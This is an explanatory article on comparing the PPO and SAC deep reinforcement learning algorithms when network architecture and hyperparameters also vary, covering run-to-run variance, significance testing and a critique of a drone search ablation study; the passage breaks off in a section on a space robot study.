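# Comparing deep reinforcement learning algorithms when the network architecture also varies, and reading a non-significant p-value

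## PPO, SAC, network architectures and training runs

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its network so that later actions score higher. Two of the most common algorithms for making these adjustments are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), and applied researchers often compare how well they suit a task. Many also vary the neural network in the same study. For example, in *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2025) trained nine combinations of algorithm and network to plan drone searches for missing people. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing what the two algorithms do, which parts of an agent belong to the algorithm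 and which to the network, and what counts as a single observation.

### A small control task

Pendulum is a standard task from Gymnasium, a library of test environments. A rod swings from a pivot, and the agent has to bring it upright and hold it there by applying torque at the pivot. At each step the agent receives an observation of three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity. Its action is a single torque between −2 and 2, according to *Pendulum v1*, Farama's reference page for the task. The reward is minus the squared angle from upright, minus a tenth of the squared angular velocity, minus a thousandth of the squared torque. A motionless upright rod earns 0, and the lowest possible reward for a step is about −16.3.

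Each Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps and starts from a random angle and velocity. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards and lies between about −3,255 and 0. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, usually by giving the centre and width of a bell curve from which the agent draws its torque. The agent explores through these random draws.

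In the literature, "training step" can mean either an environment step, which is one action and its consequence, or a gradient step, which is one small change to the network's weights. Papers mostly state training budgets in environment steps, but PPO and SAC take very different numbers of gradient steps for the same budget.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. On simulated robots, they collected a batch of 2,048 steps, went through it ten times in small portions to train the policy, then discarded it and collected another with the updated policy.

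Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that the agent can expect from each state. The difference between what followed an action and what the critic predicted is the action's advantage. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Ten passes over the same batch could carry the policy a long way from the one that collected the data, at which point the advantages no longer describe it. PPO limits this by maximizing a clipped objective:

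$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ is the weights of the policy network, $t$ is a step in the batch, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over those steps. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$. The ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the probability of that action under the weights $\theta$, divided by its probability under the weights used to collect the data, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

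Suppose a torque of 1.5 turned out better than the critic predicted. The update makes that torque more likely and the ratio rises, but past 1.2 the objective stops increasing, so this step no longer contributes to the gradient. For a torque that turned out worse than predicted, the ratio falls and the contribution stops below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped product, so the update can still correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping, which was negative because of a very low score on one task.

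### SAC

SAC keeps its old data. In the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe, every environment step goes into a replay buffer that holds up to a million of them, and each gradient step uses 256 drawn at random. A lucky swing-up from early in training can therefore shape the weights long afterwards. SAC also pursues a different goal from the plain return:

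$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states and actions that the policy produces. $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))$ is the entropy of the policy in state $s_t$, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over the possible actions. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward, and as it approaches zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying varied torques when several seem about equally good.

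SAC's critics estimate the value of taking an action in a given state. These estimates contain errors, so a policy that favours the highest estimate tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their values. To steady training, it also keeps a slowly updated copy of each critic, called a target network, which makes four critic networks in all (*SACn*, 2025). In SAC's first version, the researcher had to choose the temperature by hand. Haarnoja and colleagues later added a rule that adjusts it during training until the entropy matches a target.

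Several settings exist in only one of the two algorithms. The values below come from the control experiments of Schulman and colleagues and of Haarnoja and colleagues.

| Setting | Found in | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout length (environment steps per batch) | PPO | 2,048 |
| Passes over each batch | PPO | 10 |
| Clip width $\epsilon$ | PPO | 0.2 |
| $\lambda$, which balances observed rewards against the critic's predictions in the advantage | PPO | 0.95 |
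| Replay buffer size | SAC | 1,000,000 |
| Rate at which target networks follow the critics | SAC | 0.005 |
| Entropy target | SAC | minus the number of action dimensions |

An entropy bonus as such does not separate the two, since PPO can carry one with a fixed weight.

How an algorithm treats old data may matter a good deal when success is rare. In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) trained both algorithms to move a simulated two-armed space robot into position. SAC's agents succeeded in 78.6% of test episodes and PPO's in 7.4%. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu attribute the gap to data reuse, because PPO discards a rare success after a few passes, while SAC can draw it from its buffer repeatedly. That explanation is plausible, but their control experiments varied the discount on later rewards, the training budget and the reward formula, and did not alter the buffer.

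### Algorithm, architecture, hyperparameter, implementation

The algorithm, here PPO or SAC, is the rule that updates the agent from experience. The architecture is the structure of the neural network and its input processing. A hyperparameter is a number or option the researcher sets before training, such as the clip width or the replay buffer size. The implementation is the code that runs all of this.

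PPO needs one network that gives the probability of an action and another that gives the value of a state. SAC also needs a network for action probabilities, plus critics that take a state and an action together. The formulas above don't specify the layers or connections between input and output, and Haarnoja and colleagues call SAC "agnostic to the parameterization of the policy". For a walking robot, they used a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. For a robotic hand that had to use camera images to turn a valve, they put convolutional layers in front, which pass small filters across an image and respond to the same pattern wherever it appears.

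Memory can be added in the same way. If the angular velocity is removed from Pendulum's observation, a single observation gives the rod's position but not the direction of its swing. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries an internal record from one step to the next, so its output can also depend on earlier positions. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) gave standard algorithms recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, and did better than more specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments with hidden information.

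A researcher can vary the network architecture and the algorithm independently. Ewers and colleagues paired both an LSTM and a convolutional network with both PPO and SAC. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed one architecture and put it into SAC, PPO and other algorithms, changing only the network and its size. All of these algorithms learned more from the same amount of experience with the new architecture.

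Any result reported for PPO is a result for a particular implementation of it, though papers tend to name the algorithm and treat the code as a detail. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five public implementations of PPO with matching hyperparameters on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the better three differed in nine games by more than chance would readily explain. In three of those games, the differences disappeared when Hundal and colleagues gave every implementation the same limit on episode length.

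### Runs and seeds

A run is one complete training of one agent. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes the initial weights, the random draws used for exploration, the order in which the algorithm uses its data, and the environment's randomness, such as the starting angle of the rod. All the runs of one algorithm with one architecture, such as PPO with an LSTM, form a cell.

Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different scores because the agent produces its own training data. Slightly different initial weights lead to different torques in the first episodes, which produce different data and therefore different updates. The updated policies then visit different states in the next round. One agent may find the upright position early by chance and practise balancing while another spends the same period learning to spin, and nothing in the training procedure corrects this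 divergence.

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) isolated this effect by training a simulated drone to hover. Five PPO runs from the same seed ended with identical weights and an identical return of 18.43. Five runs from different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread, defined below) of 1.27. All runs used the same hyperparameters, hardware, environment seed and test episodes, so the agent's random choices were enough to produce the spread. The exact repetition also required a deterministic simulator. When Haridevan and colleagues connected the agent to the simulator through the usual messaging software, flight paths diverged even from the same starting state.

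The spread between runs can be large enough to mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms.

The independent unit of evidence is the training run, not the episode. Testing a trained agent on another thousand episodes gives a more precise score for that agent, but every episode uses the same weights and so shares whatever luck went into training them. Only a new training run shows what else the algorithm might have produced. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu tested each of their agents on 100 episodes, so the 500 episodes from their five SAC runs give only five independent results about SAC. The runs succeeded in 84%, 85%, 69%, 72% and 83% of their episodes. These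 rates have a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, compared with the roughly 4 points expected from chance in the test episodes alone.

### Ten invented scores

In this invented example, a researcher trains PPO and SAC on Pendulum five times each and scores each run by its average return over 100 test episodes. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
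|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −135, −165, −180, −160, −210 | −170 | 27.6 | 12.3 |
| SAC | −140, −120, −155, −145, −190 | −150 | 25.7 | 11.5 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from the mean. It is calculated by adding the squared distances from the mean, dividing by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root. The standard error is the expected size of the chance error in the mean, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With more runs, the standard error shrinks, while the standard deviation settles near a fixed value. SAC's mean is 20 points higher than PPO's, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{12.3^2+11.5^2}$, or about 16.8.

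The null hypothesis is the statement being tested, in this case that PPO and SAC would have the same mean score over an unlimited number of runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A t-test, which compares the difference in means with its standard error, gives p = 0.27 for these scores. A result is significant when its p-value is below the significance level, a threshold that the researcher sets in advance, usually at 0.05. The difference here is not significant, but that alone does not show that the two algorithms perform equally well.

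Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. If SAC's true advantage were 20 points and single runs varied as much as they do here, a test with five runs per algorithm would have a power of about 18%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% interval for SAC's advantage over PPO runs from −19 to 59 points, which includes a modest lead for PPO, no difference, and a lead for SAC more than twice the one observed.

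## An ablation that grouped nine agents by algorithm

The Pendulum example did not consider the network. In their drone search study of February 2025, Ewers and colleagues grouped the runs of their nine agents by algorithm and tested the difference between the groups. They called this an ablation study, which usually means an experiment that changes one component of a system to find out what it contributes. Neither of their two tests gave a significant result. The comparison was a side question in a paper about memory, and their main aim was to show that a new way of giving the network the drone's past path works better than older ways.

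### The search task

A drone's battery runs out long before it can cover a large wilderness, so a search planner has to send it where the missing person is most likely to be. The simulated search area is a square with 150-metre sides. The agent starts each episode with a probability map of the square, made up of four overlapping bell-shaped hills whose centres are placed at random each time. At each of up to 64 steps, the agent chooses a heading and the drone flies 8 metres in that direction. Its camera covers everything within 2.5 metres of the path.

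The reward for a step is proportional to the probability in the ground that the camera sees for the first time. A step that adds almost nothing gets a penalty of 0.5, and leaving the square gets a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Ground that the drone has already searched adds no reward, so the best heading depends on the whole path so far. An agent without information about where it has been will tend to fly over the same hill again.

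Ewers and colleagues measure success by probability efficiency, the share of all the probability in the square that the drone has seen. The dimensions above give a rough benchmark, which is not in the paper. A full path of 512 metres, seen in a strip 5 metres wide, covers at most about 11% of the square, so an agent that regularly scores well above 0.11 must be steering towards areas of higher probability.

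The ablation uses the maximum probability efficiency, the highest value a run reached during training. This can differ greatly from what a trained agent usually achieves. SAC with a fully connected network had an average maximum of 0.079, but when Ewers and colleagues had such an agent generate more than 2,000 paths, the average was only 0.009. The two figures were much closer for the best agent in the study, at 0.192 and 0.172. A maximum also favours long runs, because each extra episode is another chance to exceed the previous best.

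### Four shared architectures and one extra agent

Six of the nine agents use frame stacking, which gives the network the drone's earlier positions in one fixed-size block. PPO and SAC each process this block with three different networks: fully connected, LSTM and convolutional.

Two more agents, one for each algorithm, use the paper's new method, a recurrent autoencoder. An LSTM called the encoder compresses the path into a short list of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the path from that list. Training both to reduce the reconstruction error forces the list to retain the important information. Ewers and colleagues trained the encoder once, on 50,000 paths from an existing search planner, then froze it and used the same copy in every run. The spread between runs therefore doesn't include variation from training the encoder.

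These eight agents form a crossed design, in which every algorithm appears with every architecture. The ninth agent falls outside this design because it has no SAC counterpart. It uses recurrent PPO, a variant whose policy contains an LSTM, and receives only the drone's current position, so the LSTM has to retain the path.

### Training and results for each agent

Each run had a budget of 10 million environment steps, and each agent had at least five runs with different random seeds. Ewers and colleagues also shuffled the order of the runs as a precaution against unforeseen interactions. The same researchers' previous paper on this task, *Deep reinforcement learning for time-critical wilderness search and rescue using drones* (2025), used three runs. Both papers cite the same methodological work to support their number of runs. More runs would have added considerable training time. Excluding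 the SAC convolutional agent, average training time ranged from about 13 hours to about four days per run.

Some runs ended early because the program stopped them when it attempted an invalid update to the network. According to Ewers and colleagues, this happened only during periods of extremely poor performance. The table gives each agent's mean maximum probability efficiency and the average length of its runs in millions of steps.

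| Architecture | PPO score | SAC score | PPO steps | SAC steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame stacking, fully connected | 0.066 | 0.079 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Frame stacking, LSTM | 0.044 | 0.084 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| Frame stacking, convolutional | 0.102 | 0.036 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.176 | 0.192 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| LSTM with current position only | 0.164 (recurrent PPO) | none | 8.3 | none |

The SAC convolutional agent stopped after about 1 million steps on average, a tenth of its budget. Its score of 0.036 is the best it reached in that time, while PPO's 0.102 is the best from nearly ten times as much training. The two scores partly reflect reliability, which matters because a combination that keeps crashing is of little use to anyone planning a search. They are weaker evidence of how well SAC would search with this network if the crashes were easy to fix.

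The paper states only that each agent had at least five runs, but its averages imply that the numbers were unequal. For frame stacking with an LSTM, the mean over both algorithms is 0.058, which is closer to PPO's 0.044 than to SAC's 0.084. If that mean counts every run once, about 65% of the runs were PPO's. Unequal numbers of runs affect any average over all of an algorithm's agents.

### The two tests

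For the first test, Ewers and colleagues pooled the results from all architectures. They report a mean of 0.143 for PPO and 0.137 for SAC, and write that PPO "perhaps has a slight edge". The p-value was 0.61, and they judged the results "not conclusive".

They then picked out what they call the top frame-stacking architectures, the convolutional network for PPO and the LSTM for SAC. This time SAC was ahead, 0.154 to 0.143, with a p-value of 0.48. They again judged the results inconclusive.

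In the second comparison, PPO's agent has a convolutional network and SAC's has an LSTM, so even a tiny p-value would not have shown whether the algorithm or the network made the difference. Picking each algorithm's best agent after seeing the scores is also a problem, because the highest of three noisy averages is probably partly due to luck. Such a comparison can still help someone who only wants the best available agent.

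Ewers and colleagues call their method a "p-test" both times. No standard test has that name, and it doesn't identify the test they used, because almost every significance test produces a p-value. They also don't report how many runs each group had or whether the PPO group included recurrent PPO. Without these details, a reader cannot reproduce either p-value from the paper.

### Figures that disagree

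The paper also contains a table of results by algorithm, in which the order is reversed. SAC has a mean maximum probability efficiency of about 0.112 (standard deviation about 0.066), and PPO has a mean of about 0.098 (standard deviation about 0.054). Recurrent PPO is listed separately, at 0.164. Counting it as PPO would raise PPO's mean, but the mean would reach 0.143 only if recurrent PPO supplied about two thirds of the combined runs, and it is one agent out of five. Combining the two also wouldn't explain SAC's 0.137.

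The second comparison has a similar problem. In the per-agent results, the two selected agents have means of 0.102 for PPO and 0.084 for SAC, with standard deviations of about 0.019 and 0.017. The means reported with the test are 0.143 for PPO and 0.154 for SAC. Both are higher than any frame-stacking agent's mean, and they put SAC ahead instead of PPO. Each group may also have included the algorithm's autoencoder runs, and mixing the two could produce averages of about this size, but Ewers and colleagues describe no such mixture. PPO's mean is also 0.143 in both comparisons, although the groups should contain different runs. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

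Two other errors concern numbers outside the tests. Ewers and colleagues give a combined mean of 0.201 for the two autoencoder agents, but neither agent's own mean exceeds 0.192. The combined mean must therefore include other runs, perhaps those of a larger autoencoder agent that they trained for a separate benchmark. They also write that the SAC convolutional agent had the longest episodes of the frame-stacking agents, at 36.9 steps. The PPO version averaged 36.9 steps, and the SAC version averaged 10.1. This second error is harmless because the correct values appear alongside it.

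The mismatches between the tests and the tables matter more. Each p-value came from a particular set of runs, and we cannot tell from the published means which runs those were. So it would be a mistake to attach p = 0.61 to the difference between 0.112 and 0.098, or p = 0.48 to the difference between 0.102 and 0.084.

No correction has appeared where one might expect it. Ewers and colleagues posted the paper on 26 February 2025 and had not revised it by November 2025, and the University of Glasgow's *Jan-Hendrik Ewers* page listed no journal version in January 2026. Ewers's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Optimising wilderness missing person search through the application of machine learning*, combines a search planner with a model of how lost people move. Its abstract mentions neither PPO nor SAC and gives no sign of a revised comparison.

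### The hyperparameters

Ewers and colleagues describe the ablation as having "a consistent environment and hyperparameters". The environment was the same for every agent, but the appendix lists different hyperparameters for different architectures, even within one algorithm. The learning rate in the table below sets the size of each change to the network's weights.

| Setting | SAC, frame stacking | SAC, autoencoder | PPO, frame stacking | PPO, autoencoder |
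|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000144 | 0.0000059 | 0.000311 | 0.000436 |
| Samples per gradient step | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 64 |
| Replay buffer size | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | none | none |
| Gradient steps | 2 after every step | 100 after every 10 steps | | |
| Passes over each batch | | | 40 | 58 |
| Clip width | | | 0.148 | 0.082 |

SAC's learning rate is about 24 times as high with frame stacking as with the autoencoder. With the autoencoder, SAC also takes five times as many gradient steps for the same amount of experience. The new input, the lower learning rate and the extra gradient steps may all have contributed to the rise in SAC's score from 0.084 with its best frame-stacking network to 0.192 with the autoencoder.

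The claim of consistency fits the frame-stacking agents better. All three SAC agents of this kind have identical settings, and so do two of the three PPO agents. Nearly every setting for the third PPO agent is the other two agents' value with the first digit lowered by one: 5,126 steps per batch instead of 6,126, 30 passes instead of 40, and a clip width of 0.048 instead of 0.148. The number of parallel environments also falls from 8 to 7, although Ewers and colleagues write that every model trained with 8 workers. Tuning would hardly produce this pattern, and a spreadsheet error seems more likely. If so, the agent probably trained with the same settings as the other two. If the printed values are correct, this agent had a much tighter limit on its updates than the others, which could have affected its score.

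### From "not conclusive" to "similar"

Ewers and colleagues were right to call both tests inconclusive. They did not rank PPO higher because of its 0.006 lead, and they write in their discussion that finding the better algorithm across all architectures needs further investigation. They also describe their result as specific to the application.

Their claim that SAC has an edge with the autoencoder reasonably describes the scores, 0.192 and 0.176. They write that the results "clearly show" this edge, but they report no test for this pair. They add that it agrees with Mock and Muknahallipatna (2023), who found that SAC coped better than PPO with large observations. Their previous paper cited the same finding as a reason to use SAC for drone search.

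In their conclusion, which goes further than the tests allow, Ewers and colleagues write that SAC did better with the proposed architecture, while the two algorithms "were similar for the rest". A p-value of 0.61 does not establish similarity, and the scores for individual agents suggest that the algorithms differed. With the convolutional network, PPO's mean was almost three times SAC's, and with the frame-stacking LSTM, SAC's was almost twice PPO's. Differences in opposite directions can largely cancel in an average over architectures. Their next sentence reports the larger of these two gaps, noting that PPO with the convolutional network was the best of the non-recurrent agents and SAC with the same network was the worst.

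## What fixed environments and hyperparameters do and do not make equal

The nine drone agents shared an environment but not hyperparameters, contrary to the paper's description. Even identical hyperparameters would not have guaranteed a fair comparison, because a value that works well for PPO can work badly for SAC. Researchers can hold many things equal, and each choice changes what the comparison measures.

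| Held equal | Question the comparison can answer |
|---|---|
| Environment and reward | Which complete agent does better on this task? |
| Observations and their normalization | Which does better from the same inputs? |
| Network size | Which makes better use of a network of this size? |
| Hyperparameter values | Which does better at these particular values? |
| Tuning effort | Which does better after the same amount of searching for good values? |
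| Code | Which does better as this library implements it? |
| Environment steps | Which learns more from the same amount of experience? |
| Gradient steps | Which learns more from the same number of changes to its weights? |
| Hours on given hardware | Which produces the better agent by a deadline? |

Some quantities can't be made equal at the same time. For example, PPO and SAC normally can't have both the same number of environment steps and the same number of gradient steps.

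### Environment, observations and network

Two software libraries can implement a task of the same name differently. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives an example from Atari games in which the player has several lives. By default, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end an episode when the player loses one life, while Gymnasium and Dopamine continue until the game is over. Castro trained DQN, an older algorithm for tasks with a short list of possible actions, under both rules, and the choice of rule greatly affected its scores. A researcher who takes PPO from one library and SAC from another may therefore change the task along with the algorithm. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu guarded against this in their space robot study by computing a hash, a short code derived from the environment's configuration, and checking that it was the same for all ten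 runs.

Two algorithms can receive different inputs from the same environment. PPO implementations commonly rescale each component of the observation using its running mean and standard deviation, while SAC implementations often use the raw values. In Pendulum, the angular velocity can reach 8 while the cosine never exceeds 1, so rescaling changes the relative size of the network's inputs. If only PPO gets rescaled inputs, the rescaling may account for part of any difference in scores. Giving both algorithms the same inputs better isolates the effect of the update rule, but it is also reasonable to compare them with their usual preprocessing, as people actually use them.

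Network size is hard to equalize because, even with identical layers, SAC has four critic networks and PPO has one. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest fixing one algorithm's network and testing the other with several sizes. A crossed design partly does this, since it tests every algorithm with every architecture.

### One learning rate for two algorithms

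The same learning rate doesn't have the same effect in PPO and SAC, because the two algorithms take different numbers of gradient steps, on different data and towards different objectives.

In this invented example, a researcher has used PPO on Pendulum for some time with a learning rate of 0.003. The researcher now trains SAC at the same rate, then tries three lower rates for both algorithms. The table gives mean scores from five runs each, and scores closer to zero are better.

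| Learning rate | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −610 | −210 |
| 0.0003 | −390 | −150 |
| 0.001 | −230 | −240 |
| 0.003 | −170 | −480 |

At the shared learning rate of 0.003, PPO is ahead by 310 points. If the researcher had started from 0.0003, SAC would have been ahead by 240. When each algorithm uses the best of its four rates, SAC leads by 20. The 310-point gap is real, but it matters only to someone who has to use a rate of 0.003.

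This kind of reversal has happened in published research. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024) describes how the inventors of the SimPLe algorithm proposed judging Atari agents after only 100,000 actions and showed that SimPLe beat Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. Rainbow's settings came from experiments about 500 times as long. Another group then tuned Rainbow for the short budget, without changing the algorithm, and it beat SimPLe.

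Equal tuning requires, at a minimum, trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. If a researcher tries six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter, Patterson and colleagues would try six combinations for an algorithm with two, not thirty-six. They also advise widening the search when the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it does for PPO in the table. The researcher should try 0.01 before concluding that −170 is the best PPO can do, since a better result might eliminate SAC's 20-point lead.

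Tuning can also inflate scores, just as picking the best of several drone agents can. Suppose all the settings are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 12 points, roughly as in the earlier Pendulum example. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of four averages will overstate the true score by about 12 points, and the best of twenty by about 22. An algorithm tuned over twenty settings would then appear about 10 points better than an equally good one tuned over four, a gap half the size of SAC's lead.

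The usual remedy is to choose the setting with one group of runs, train it again from new seeds, and report only the new runs. Patterson and colleagues consider this a reasonable start and much better than tuning by hand. It removes the inflation, but the first runs may still have led to the wrong choice, and the confidence interval from the new runs doesn't include that uncertainty. They therefore propose resampling the runs of every setting many times and choosing a setting again each time, so that the final interval does include it.

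When the architecture also varies, the researcher has to decide whether to tune each algorithm once or separately for each architecture. Tuning once shows how well a single setting works across architectures. Tuning separately takes several times as much compute but shows what each combination of algorithm and architecture can achieve. Patterson and colleagues list untuned agents in ablations among the field's common errors, because settings chosen for an agent with one component may not suit the agent when that component is removed.

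### How much the settings matter

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much PPO gains from separate tuning in each environment. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

$E$ is the set of environments, and $|E|$ is the number of them. $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the algorithm's average score in environment $e$ with hyperparameter setting $h$, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all scores in that environment. The first term uses the best setting for each environment, and the second uses the best single setting for all of them. If setting A scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments and setting B scores 0.5 and 0.8, tuning separately for each environment gives an average of 0.85. The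 best single setting is B, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues varied four hyperparameters of PPO over five values each, giving 625 settings, and trained each setting 200 times on each of five simulated robots. They repeated this for several versions of PPO that normalize different quantities, for a total of 4.3 million runs. Some settings that did very well on one robot did badly on another, even though the robots were fairly similar. All three ways of normalizing the advantage raised PPO's tuned score but also made it more sensitive to its hyperparameters. With two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. Normalizing the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

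These results are relevant to PPO in practice because normalizing the advantage is common. An experiment that normalizes the advantage without the tuning may miss much of the benefit. Adkins and colleagues did not test SAC, so we can't tell from their figures whether PPO or SAC is easier to tune.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether the hyperparameter value that works best in one situation also works best in another. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter in two agents derived from DQN, on 26 Atari games, with five runs per setting and about 108,000 runs in all. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values in each situation and measured how much the rankings changed between situations. A score of 0 means the order never changed.

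The best hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from a budget of 100,000 actions to one of 10 million. They carried over worst between games, where the best batch size in one could be the worst in another. The agreement between agents is only limited evidence that values would carry over between PPO and SAC, because the two agents tested were variants of the same algorithm and took the same number of gradient steps. Obando-Ceron and colleagues call the agreement "somewhat expected" for that reason.

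Later work found that settings other than hyperparameters also affect performance. Castro varied how many past frames DQN receives and how many frames each action lasts, and both changed its performance substantially. Many researchers would consider these settings part of the environment and not think to tune them.

### Differences in the code

Details of the code can matter as much as the published algorithm. A standard reference is a 2020 case study of PPO and its predecessor TRPO by Engstrom and colleagues. Obando-Ceron and colleagues cite it for the point that small changes in implementation can have a big impact on results.

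Patterson and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to repeat the experiment that introduced SAC. That experiment compared SAC with DDPG, an older algorithm that also learns from a replay buffer, on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. When they followed the paper's description, SAC scored lower than the paper had reported. Several examples in the original code made the agent act at random for its first 10,000 steps, which the paper didn't mention. When they added this phase, SAC's mean score closely matched the published one.

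They then gave DDPG settings that others had tuned for it and simpler exploration noise. Over 30 runs, with no random phase for either algorithm, DDPG performed as well as SAC and probably better. Adding the random phase improved both. The original gap seems to have come largely from the baseline's settings and possibly from a bug in how one library handled the end of an episode. Results on one robot are not enough to overturn SAC's general advantage over DDPG, but they show that a ranking can depend heavily on details outside the update rule.

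Hundal and colleagues tested whether switching to a different implementation of the same algorithm could, by itself, change a study's conclusions. They found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated such implementations as interchangeable. They then repeated three experiments from one such study, by Islam and colleagues, which had looked for the best hyperparameters for DDPG on HalfCheetah. They used the same hyperparameters but the Stable-Baselines3 implementation of DDPG.

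| Hyperparameter | Original result | Result with the other implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 units best | 400 and 300 level with 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No scaling best | No clear difference |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

Hundal and colleagues describe the first two outcomes as flipped, although in both cases a winner became a tie and no loser became a winner. They trained each setting five times and used a strict standard for calling one better, so some of the change may come from limited data instead of the code. A reader who chose a network or a reward scale from the original study still could not count on the same advantage in a different library.

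Taking PPO and SAC from one library removes some of these differences, such as those in how the code ends episodes or limits large updates. But a library can still have an excellent PPO and a mediocre SAC.

### Steps, updates and hours

Giving each algorithm the same number of environment steps suits tasks where experience is hard to collect, such as training on a physical robot, but it leaves computation unequal. With the drone study's frame-stacking settings, 10 million environment steps would give PPO about 1.6 million gradient steps and SAC 20 million, assuming SAC makes its two updates after every environment step.

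Giving each algorithm the same number of gradient steps would favour the one that gets more out of each update, and updates differ in how much computation they need. One PPO update may use 64 samples and one SAC update 1,024, and SAC has extra networks to train. Training hours measure computation more directly, but they also depend on the hardware and the quality of the code.

The difference between steps and hours is greatest in simulators that run thousands of copies of an environment in parallel on a graphics processor. Adkins and colleagues used such a simulator. They reported 13 trillion steps in about 4.5 years of processor time, or roughly 90,000 steps per second including PPO's updates, so collecting each step of experience took almost no time.

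In an invented example, PPO needs 50 million environment steps to solve a task, and SAC needs 1 million, taking one gradient step after each. The processor handles 90,000 PPO steps or 500 SAC updates per second.

| Measure | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 50 million | 1 million |
| Time in the parallel simulator | 9 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Time collecting data on a physical robot, at 20 steps per second | 29 days | 14 hours |

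SAC needs a fiftieth of the experience but takes more than three times as long in the simulator. On the physical robot, where collecting data takes most of the time, SAC is clearly the better choice. Giving SAC fewer updates per step could change the order in the simulator again, so even a comparison by hours depends on tuning.

The size of the budget matters as well as its unit. Patterson and colleagues note that shortening Atari experiments dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms, perhaps because short budgets favour agents that learn aggressively. Readers can check whether the ranking depends on where training stopped if a paper reports learning curves rather than only final scores.

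### SAC ahead on a space robot

Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu controlled the environment carefully in their space robot study. They simulated two arms with four joints each, moving in a plane on a fixed spacecraft. At each step the agent receives 24 numbers describing the arms and their targets, and makes small changes to the eight joint angles. An episode succeeds if, within 1,000 steps, both arms are within a centimetre and 15 degrees of their targets at the same time.

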